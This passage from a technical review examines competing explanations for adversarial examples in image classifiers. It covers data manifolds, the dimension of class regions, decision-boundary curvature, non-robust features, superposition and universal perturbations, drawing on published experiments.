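Stutz and colleagues regard errors on the manifold as ordinary test errors found by an attacker's search. When they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, in step with the falling test error, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. The objection therefore limits the fourth view without refuting it, because the tiny, meaningless perturbations the view is meant to explain behave differently from errors on the manifold.

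The generative networks only approximate the manifold, so some decoded images may lie off it. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this, especially for faces. But this approximation can't explain the errors on the transformed letters, where they knew the manifold exactly.

The effect of extra training data fits the theorem of Melamed and colleagues better than it fits Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that overfitting causes the fragility of deep networks. More data normally reduces overfitting, but more images from the same subspace still do not constrain the weights perpendicular to it.

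### Do perturbations leave the manifold more than chance predicts?

If the fourth view is right, adversarial perturbations should point mostly off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found this for ordinary attacks. When they looked for the point on the manifold closest to an adversarial letter, they almost always got the original image back, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. But a random perturbation would also be nearly perpendicular, because with the font and letter fixed, their manifold has only about six dimensions in a space of 784.

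Shamir and colleagues compared their adversarial perturbations with random ones. They found the directions along the manifold near an image by training autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it, and slightly changing each entry of the code. The table converts their average length ratios into shares of squared length. The second-to-last column shows how much longer a perturbation had to be when they confined the attack to the manifold. The last column shows how much longer the flat-boundary rule from the second view predicts it would have to be in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

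| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | Share of perturbation on the manifold | Share for a random direction | Extra length on the manifold | Extra length in a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

The adversarial perturbations are almost entirely off the manifold, but random perturbations are just as far off it in every case except CIFAR-10. Per direction, these networks seem about as sensitive along the manifold as away from it, and the MNIST network is more sensitive along it. This counts against the claim that training creates especially steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold, but is compatible with the weaker claim that training fails to remove slopes that were there before.

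The comparison depends on how accurately the autoencoders estimate the on-manifold directions. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, about 26 times the length of a typical adversarial perturbation. If the estimated directions were largely wrong, the results would resemble those for a random subspace for any network. The directions can't have been wholly wrong, because the on-manifold part of a perturbation often made visual sense. In one case, it started to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2.

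The view also predicts that a classifier would become more robust if it ignored the off-manifold directions. There are so many of them that they account for most of the network's total sensitivity, even if the network isn't unusually sensitive to any one of them. A classifier could ignore them with little loss of accuracy, which is not true of a random set of directions. On CIFAR-10, confining the attack to the estimated manifold raised the average l2 distance to an error from about 0.30 to 1.87, slightly more than the l2 size of a change of 8/255 to every pixel value. Ignoring the off-manifold directions completely would therefore make the classifier much more robust.

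Several groups have built defences that project each image onto a learned manifold before classifying it. Their results have not convincingly confirmed this view so far. Stutz and colleagues judged that only adversarial training had proved effective among the defences proposed by 2018. The projection is usually computed by a neural network too, so an attacker can search for a small perturbation that makes that network reconstruct the wrong image.

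## Fifth view: each class region extends over almost all of input space

The fourth view concerns a network's behaviour close to the data manifold, whereas Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole of input space. They found that the inputs a standard network confidently labels "cat" spread out in nearly every direction and include images that look like static to a person. They conclude that each class region passes close to every image, so a tiny perturbation is enough to reach it. As in the third view, high dimension causes the sensitivity, but here it is the dimension of the network's class regions, which training can change.

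### Sampling the inputs that a network is sure about

A network's perceptual manifold for a class c is the set of all inputs that it assigns to c with a probability above 0.9:

perceptual manifold = {x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here D is the number of pixel values. Despite the similar name, this set is very different from the data manifold.

Salvatore and colleagues sample it by starting from an image whose pixel values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. They repeatedly move the image along the gradient of log p(c | x), clip pixel values to that range, and stop when p(c | x) passes 0.9. This resembles PGD with a chosen target class and no limit on perturbation size. They drew up to a million samples per class.

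CLIP needs a different definition because it has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a text into two vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. The perceptual manifold of a text contains every image that scores at least 0.6 with that text. This threshold is strict, since photographs of cats score only about 0.3 with a text such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25.

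### Two ways to estimate dimension

The participation ratio measures how many directions share the variation among the samples. If λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

The two-nearest-neighbour method uses only local distances. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds a value μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ, so its median is about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, and using too few makes the estimate too low. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their results for perceptual manifolds as lower bounds.

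| Network | Participation ratio, network's class | Participation ratio, natural images | Two-neighbour estimate, network's class | Two-neighbour estimate, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network (3,072 pixel values) | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" (3,072) | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, LSUN scenes (150,528) | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |
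| Standard ImageNet ResNet-50 (150,528) | over 130,000 | 20 | not measured | not measured |

LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. As a control, the experimenters gave CLIP a string of random letters instead of a description, and the estimates were no different from those for real scenes. Samples for both the bedroom text and the random letters looked like noise.

Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between 3,060 and about 10 an exponential misalignment between networks and people. No input can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the ten classes' perceptual manifolds don't overlap and can't each fill most of the cube. They can, however, all pass close to nearly every point.

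### Why a region with more dimensions should be closer

A simplified model quantifies how the distance from an image to a class region depends on the region's dimension. The region is a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point in the D-dimensional unit cube, and the image is another random point in the cube. Each coordinate of both points has variance 1/12, so their squared difference along any direction averages 1/6.

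The ellipsoid has no thickness along D − d of the directions, which together contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. Along the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid reaches out to about R, the root mean square of its semi-axes. This gives

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Salvatore and colleagues consider inputs of CIFAR-10 size and ellipsoids with semi-axes between 6 and 30. They report that the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid, which is nearly as large as between two random points, and falls to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

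The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is an l2 distance of about 7, more than 20 times the 0.30 that Shamir and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images and the nearest errors they could find. Even if the ellipsoid is so large that the second term vanishes, the squared distance at 3,060 dimensions is still 2, which is an l2 distance of 1.4.

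Real perceptual manifolds also differ fundamentally from the ellipsoid. A network's probabilities change continuously, so any input with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that also exceed 0.9. Strictly speaking, every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, even in robust networks. The estimates describe how widely the samples spread, which depends on how the experimenters draw them.

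### How much the starting noise contributes

Every sample starts as noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops once the probability passes 0.9. For a standard network, this takes only a very short move, so the samples are the original noise plus a slight change. Their participation ratio must therefore be close to that of the noise.

The reported figures fit this closely. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out how much a limited number of samples lowers the participation ratio. For independent noise, their result becomes

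1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(number of pixel values)

A million noise images not altered by any network would thus give estimates of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet. These are almost exactly the values reported for the two standard networks, and the CLIP estimate is slightly higher. Salvatore and colleagues also found that samples from standard networks have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise.

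If the search started from photographs of other classes, the samples for "cat" would be slightly perturbed photographs. Their participation ratio would probably be close to the 10 or 20 of natural images, even though the network and its perceptual manifold were the same. Salvatore and colleagues did run the search from natural images, but they report only how far it moved the images. This distance was slightly shorter than when the search started from noise, and the two distances were strongly correlated across networks.

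They also checked how the estimates change with the number of samples. On CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off as the sample size approached a million. The two-neighbour estimate kept rising with the logarithm of the sample size, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same. More samples can't remove the influence of the starting noise, since every sample starts from noise.

The experiments show that a standard network has a confident example of any class close to almost any noise image. This alone is not surprising, because by the third view's reasoning, a region that holds just 1% of the cube lies within an l2 distance of about 0.9 of half of all noise images. The short distances from natural images are more informative, because these images take up almost none of the cube and no such theorem applies to them.

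An earlier method supports the high estimates without using noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) placed a random d-dimensional flat subspace through a training image from outside the target class. They searched this subspace for an input that the network assigned to the target class with a probability of at least 50%. Two flat subspaces of a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, so if the search starts to succeed at d dimensions, the class region has about D − d dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, the estimated dimension exceeded 3,000 for every class.

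This estimate also depends partly on distance, because it measures how much of the view from the starting image the region takes up, and a closer region takes up more. Both methods therefore confirm that the class regions are close to everything, but neither measures dimension separately from distance.

### Does high dimension cause the sensitivity?

A classifier can be robust even if its class regions extend over all of input space. Suppose every image is uniformly grey, with pixel values of 0.25 in one class and 0.75 in the other, and a network classifies images by whether their average brightness is above or below 0.5. Each class region fills half the cube. Noise images have an average brightness very close to 0.5, so if the logits change steeply there, a tiny change to the image makes the network confident. The sampler would give an estimate of almost 3,072 dimensions, although the images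 within each class are identical. An attacker would still have to change the pixel values of a grey image by an average of 0.25 to alter its label.

The main evidence that dimension matters in real networks comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust the network, the lower its participation ratio and the farther the search had to move from a noise image. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, still about 25 times that of natural images. A set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. None of the CIFAR-10 networks was trained to have a low-dimensional perceptual manifold.

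Samples from the most robust networks sometimes resemble real objects. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, horses, dogs and deer were recognisable, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. This suggests that the measurements reflect something these networks have learned. However, the resemblance is limited, because the main directions of variation in the samples match those of natural images barely better than chance.

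The correlation has several possible explanations besides the one Salvatore and colleagues propose. Adversarial training could push the class regions away from the images and, separately, make the samples less varied. The sampler could also produce part of the correlation. When a network is less sensitive to small changes, the search has to move farther, and a longer path removes more of the starting noise. A low participation ratio would then be a sign of a long distance, not its cause.

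The fixed threshold of 0.9 complicates the comparison too. On test images they classify correctly, standard networks often give the correct class a probability of at least 0.95, while robust networks give it only 0.6 to 0.7. A robust network's perceptual manifold for "cat" therefore excludes many ordinary cat images. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant also changes the size of a perceptual manifold without moving the decision boundary.

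One of the 18 networks fits the proposed explanation poorly. Its robust accuracy is 43.21%, but its participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples all look like noise. A network can evidently become considerably more robust while some of its classes still spread over nearly all the dimensions.

Fort and colleagues even found the opposite trend among many networks trained with different settings, where those with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to Gaussian noise and to the 15 corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. Networks that were wider or trained on more data also had higher-dimensional regions, while networks trained on random labels had lower-dimensional ones. Averaging the outputs of several networks was the only change that both improved accuracy and lowered the dimension.

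These results don't strictly contradict the later ones, because they concern corruptions rather than attacks, and the two methods measure dimension differently. But it is odd that a higher dimension should go with fewer errors in noise and more adversarial errors, because the second view links the two kinds of error. Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli worked on both studies, but the 2026 paper doesn't mention the discrepancy.

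An experiment that changed the dimension directly would be more informative than further correlations. Researchers could train networks to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds without showing them any adversarial examples, then test whether robust accuracy rises. An easier check is to compare classes within a single network, since their participation ratios differ widely. If dimension is the cause, images should be harder to push into the classes with the lowest ratios.

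### Fifty directions to the nearest boundary

The fifth view implies that an attacker can change the label with short perturbations in many different directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for such perturbations around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly searched for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, until they had 50. They kept the pixel values of every altered image between 0 and 1.

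They did this for a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of the two ResNet-50s when an attacker may move the input up to a given l2 distance along only the first or only the tenth direction.

| l2 distance | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
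|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

In the network with ordinary training, the tenth direction was nearly as useful to an attacker as the first when the input could be moved by up to 0.25. The distance to the boundary grew most over the first few directions and slowly after that. The perturbations became noticeable to a person only beyond the fiftieth direction for this network, and at about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

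Errors also lie between these 50 directions. Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of the directions for each image and searched along each combination for the boundary. The average distance rose smoothly as they added directions, although in some images the boundary was much farther between two directions than along either one. They counted only boundary points with valid pixel values. This excluded up to 60% of the random combinations in the network with ordinary training, so the average distances may be too short.

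These measurements count against earlier suggestions that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets (Szegedy and colleagues) or that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them (Yu and colleagues, 2019). A narrow pocket or spike wouldn't contain errors along 50 perpendicular directions and in the space between them. But 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072, so the errors could still form a region that is wide in some directions and very thin in most others. The results are compatible with the fifth view but don't test its claim about nearly all directions.

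The flat boundary of the second view is only an approximation. The shortest perturbation meets a flat boundary at a right angle, so every direction perpendicular to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, would provide at most nine perpendicular routes, so a boundary that is close in 50 perpendicular directions almost certainly bends.

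The results were weaker on MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. This is probably because most pixel values in those images are already close to 0 or 1, so they can move only one way.

### How much the boundary bends

To measure the bending, Paiton and colleagues calculated the principal curvatures of the boundary, which describe how sharply a surface bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Each curvature equals 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the bend. The calculation needs second derivatives, so they trained new networks with smooth units in place of ReLUs. They measured the curvature near 50 images.

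At every point they examined, the boundary curved one way along some directions and the opposite way along others. It curved more sharply within the subspaces of short perturbations than within random subspaces. This explains why *Robustness of classifiers*, by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, could find that networks closely followed the flat-boundary rule. Its experiment confined the attacker to random subspaces, where the boundary curves less.

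Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter, especially near them. This counts somewhat against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, although a flat boundary doesn't require the logits to change linearly. Although the nearest errors were farther away after adversarial training, the 50 nearest usually included a wider variety of wrong classes. This was true for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50.

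Training method affected distance and curvature far more than the choice between the two architectures did. With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 and the WideResNet were about equally far from the boundary. With adversarial training, the WideResNet was somewhat farther away, but that difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training itself. Both are residual convolutional networks, so the experiments can't show whether a network of a very different design would have the same geometry. Paiton and colleagues also trained only one copy of each version on CIFAR-10, and for the WideResNet they measured curvature near only ten images, using eight directions for each.

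Accuracy on clean images may matter more than this comparison suggests. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, found that more accurate convolutional networks have less boundary surface.

Paiton and colleagues also dispute how earlier researchers calculated curvature. They tested the published formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal 1 divided by the radius. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis was wrong by about 150 on average, and one Poole and colleagues published in 2016 by 0.1.

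The smaller error is harmless, since it only adds a zero to the list of curvatures. The surface of a sphere in ten dimensions has nine principal curvatures, but the formula by Poole and colleagues returns ten values, the last of them zero. That zero counts as an error of 1, which averages to exactly 0.1 over the ten values, and the same reasoning reproduces the formula's error for every sphere in the test. The formula in the thesis is the same except that it doesn't scale the gradient to a length of 1. If Moosavi-Dezfooli did scale it in the experiments, the measured curvatures were correct apart from the extra zero. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier measurements may have been right, and their own results confirm the main finding that networks with more sharply curved boundaries are easier to attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had also used curvature to explain universal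 perturbations, which belong to the sixth view.

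## Sixth view: different models learn the same fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that an adversarial perturbation changes patterns that predict the class it produces. Most of the explanations so far treat the perturbation as unrelated to that class, just a short route across a boundary that runs too close to the image. People don't notice the predictive patterns, but they are present in photographs and help a network classify new ones. Because the patterns come from the images and not from a single training run, other networks should learn them too. This would explain transfer, which most of the geometric accounts leave open.

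### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues call any function that turns an image into a number a feature. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and every feature f has mean zero and variance 1 over all images. A feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

so that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker adds the worst perturbation δ within the limit to every image:

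average of the smallest y · f(x + δ) > 0

A fragile (or "non-robust") feature helps predict the correct label, but a small adversarial perturbation can make it indicate the wrong one. Ordinary training favours fragile and robust features equally, because any feature that helps prediction lowers the loss.

A small example shows why a network would rely on a fragile feature. Suppose one pattern has an average strength of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second pattern averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. A classifier that uses only the first pattern is right 84% of the time, while one that uses only the second is wrong about once in 3.5 million images. The most accurate classifier weights each pattern by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 250. Its boundary is only 0.10 from a typical image. Ignoring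 the second pattern would increase that distance to 1, but accuracy would fall to 84%.

This resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, which also leans towards a direction of low variance. Their tilt comes from overfitting, whereas the tilt here makes the classifier better on new images. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian classes like these, adversarial training makes the classifier act as if every direction varied more than it does. That lowers the weight on the second pattern.

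The definition of a fragile feature is broad enough to include the score x₁ + 20x₂ from the fourth view, which is useful because of x₁ and fragile because of x₂, even though x₂ is unrelated to the class. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on an experiment to show that in real images the fragile part itself helps predict the class.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

They first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they picked a new label and used PGD to push the network's output towards it, with a perturbation of l2 size at most 0.5. They saved the perturbed image under the new label. For example, a cat image that the ResNet-50 now classified as a deer was labelled "deer", although a person would still clearly see a cat. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered test images with their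 correct labels.

They picked the new labels either at random or by always taking the next class on the list. They also repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, with perturbations of l2 size up to 3.

| Training images | Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
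| Perturbed, label of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Only the perturbations consistently linked the training images to the correct meaning of their labels, so the perturbations must have contained information about the classes.

The last row is the strongest evidence. In that training set every cat has the label "deer", so a network that learned from what people see would call clean cats deer and have close to zero accuracy. The new network gave only 16.2% of clean test images the next class's label. When the experimenters computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave 65.5% of test images the next class's label and 5.8% the correct one. Small perturbations hardly change a robust network's output, so they add little for a new network to learn from.

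One possible flaw is that a perturbation could slightly strengthen the visible patterns of the new class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could explain a small amount of accuracy when the new labels are random. It can't explain the result in the last row, because there the visible patterns of the original class are much stronger and point to the wrong answer.

The experiment also counts against the simplest version of the fourth view. Suppose an attacker shifts x₂ in that view's two-value example and assigns random new labels. A new classifier can learn these labels from x₂, but x₂ is always 0 in clean data, so the classifier would have to guess on clean examples. Shamir and colleagues' explanation, that the new network roughly recreates the old boundary, avoids this problem because their boundary bends around individual images. On their account, the perturbations contain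 real information about the boundary near each image, but that information need not form a pattern that occurs in photographs.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated image until the two produced similar activations in the network's second-to-last layer. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. A new network trained on the altered images with ordinary training reached 85.4% accuracy on clean test images and 48.2% under attack at an l2 size of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. Changing only the training images therefore made the network much more robust, but still less robust than adversarial training on the original images, which gave 82.5% under the same attack.

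According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, several research groups that initially doubted these results later replicated and extended them in the online journal *Distill*.

### Perturbations without useful features

In the same discussion, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that mislead one network but do not transfer to others, and found that a new network can't learn to classify clean images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this as a counterexample showing that fragile features are not the only source of adversarial errors. A network that used no fragile features might still be vulnerable to perturbations like Nakkiran's. His result also supports the proposed link between features and transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer lacked useful information.

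Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether fragile features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They tested three kinds of training that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar outputs for different versions of one image, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden parts, and diffusion models learn to turn noise into images. Fragile features were of little use in all three, whereas robust features and natural images were useful across kinds of training. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

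This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not contradict it, because they defined usefulness only by how well a feature predicts the label. It suggests that perturbations should transfer less well between networks that learned in different ways. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on robust features without labels were still largely vulnerable to AutoAttack, so filtering the images is not a general remedy.

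### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues trace the fragility to patterns in the images. Another proposal traces it to the way a network stores what it has learned. In this proposal, a feature is a property of the input that a hidden layer represents as a direction. The layer's activations h are a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength a of its property:

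h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular. This is superposition. It usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any given input. To read off feature j, the network projects h onto vⱼ. If the directions have length 1, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ) over all other features i

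The added sum is interference, and an attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly. If 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.005 per feature to the reading for j, or 0.5 in total. The same accumulation happens over pixels in the first view.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, linked this interference to adversarial examples. In a small artificial network, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

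Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared, since a network can represent more features when each is usually absent. Greater superposition generally made the reconstruction more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

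Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse, whether adversarial training changes superposition. It lowered the number of features per dimension, and in a pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. Robust networks were often more robust than their superposition predicted, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps also matters.

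Nobody can directly measure superposition in a photograph classifier, because its true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. They expected reconstruction to be harder when more features overlap. Among ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training, reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks. They couldn't think of a cause other than reduced overlap, but adversarial training might make the activations simpler or less varied without changing how much the features overlap.

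They also counted active features in the last stage of ResNet-18. On average, clean images activated 126, PGD images 351, and FGSM images 128. The increase under PGD is what we would expect if the attack worked through many interfering features. But FGSM also misleads ordinary networks, so an attack probably doesn't need to activate many extra features in that layer to succeed.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

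Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation the overlaps favour. In their artificial task, each class has its own input values, and the correct label is the class whose values have the largest sum. The experimenters can therefore calculate whether a perturbation has changed the correct answer. The network is linear and has fewer hidden units than classes:

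h = Ex, and the logit of class c is w_c · h

An attacker who wants to turn class a into class b has to increase the difference between their logits. A perturbation δ changes that difference by

(w_b − w_a) · Eδ

For a given l2 size, the change is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(w_b − w_a). This perturbation changes class i's inputs in proportion to v_i · (w_b − w_a), where v_i is the direction in which those inputs move the hidden units. The best attack would change only the inputs of classes a and b if these directions were perpendicular, but when they overlap it also changes inputs that belong to unrelated classes, so it looks arbitrary.

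PGD found perturbations in nearly the predicted directions. The cosine between the predicted and actual directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weak evidence for the theory, because PGD follows the gradient, and the predicted direction is the gradient of the logit difference in a linear network.

When the network had as many hidden units as classes, superposition disappeared. The directions became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. With a fixed number of hidden units, adding classes increased superposition and steadily lowered robust accuracy. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial errors, at least in a task that a network without superposition can solve exactly.

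Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs. These models split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The researchers inserted a narrow layer before the final logits. If the attack exploits overlaps between classes, a perturbation that changes the prediction from truck to car should also change the logits of other classes by predictable amounts. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 with a layer of 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. The narrowest network classified 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the widest.

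A high correlation doesn't explain why a small perturbation is enough to fool the network. It only describes how the attack passes through the last layer. Once a perturbation has moved the hidden activations from the truck direction towards the car direction, the overlaps determine what happens to the other logits. The low correlation at 10 dimensions also suggests that overlaps between classes explain little about ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which have enough dimensions for ten classes and are still easy to fool. Overlaps between features in earlier layers could matter more, but the experiment didn't measure them.

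Stevinson and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the weights also concentrated the activations in fewer dimensions, even without the narrow layer. As the number of dimensions needed to cover 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that regularisation could therefore create vulnerabilities, the opposite of its effect in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers. The correlation doesn't measure robustness, so it doesn't establish this on its own. They present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial errors.

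### One perturbation for most images and several networks

The perturbations described so far depend on the image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single perturbations that change the labels a network gives to most ImageNet photographs. Their method goes through a set of 10,000 training images and, whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, adds the smallest change that makes it succeed. After each addition, the method brings the perturbation back within the size limit.

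These perturbations are hard to see at an l-infinity size of 10/255. The table shows how often each one changed the predicted label on 50,000 images that were not used to compute it. Each row is the network used to compute the perturbation, and each column is the network tested.

| Computed on | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
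| VGG-F | 71.8% | 93.7% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

Every perturbation worked best on the network it was computed for. Transfer was strongest between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same design, and between VGG-F and CaffeNet. Even between very different designs, at least 39% of the labels changed. All six networks are convolutional and learned from ImageNet, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared general design.

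On GoogLeNet, most perturbed images received one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of input space. A network has many universal perturbations, and computing one from the images in a different order gave a new perturbation almost perpendicular to the others. This may be why retraining helped only a little. After VGG-F trained for five more passes on data that included images altered by one of ten such perturbations, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7% before retraining.

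### A geometric proof from shared curvature

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) gave two geometric conditions under which universal perturbations must exist. In the simpler case, the decision boundary is flat near each image, and the shortest perturbations of nearly all images lie close to one m-dimensional subspace. A random vector in that subspace has a component of about 1/√m of its length along any one image's shortest perturbation. It therefore reaches most boundaries once its length is about √m times the distance to the boundary, if the attacker can choose whether to add or subtract it for each image. For random noise, the factor is the square root of the full number of input dimensions.

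For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is 9. But the proof only guarantees a universal perturbation with a length of √(em)/δ times the distance, where e is about 2.72 and δ is the share of images that it may fail to mislead. A perturbation guaranteed to mislead 90% of images is about 49 times the distance, not much less than the factor of 55 for random noise on CIFAR-10. For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore concluded that flat boundaries don't fully explain how small universal perturbations are.

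Curvature provides a shorter route. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional slice, the boundary is a circle of radius R and the image lies inside it, at a distance D from the nearest point. Moving the image at a right angle to the shortest perturbation would never reach a flat boundary, but it reaches the circle after a distance of

√(2RD − D²)

If R is 13 times D, this is 5D. If the boundary bends in this way around nearly every image along the same sideways direction, that direction can serve as a universal perturbation, even if the images' shortest perturbations have nothing in common.

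The theorem makes this precise for a shared m-dimensional subspace in which most directions curve strongly enough. With D set to 1 and κ measuring how sharply the boundary bends, a universal perturbation exists with a length of at most

1/√κ + √(2·log(2/δ)/m)/κ

The first term corresponds to the sideways move. The second allows for random directions that aren't exactly perpendicular to an image's shortest perturbation, and it shrinks as the subspace gains dimensions. The theorem also excludes the share of images for which the chosen direction isn't curved enough.

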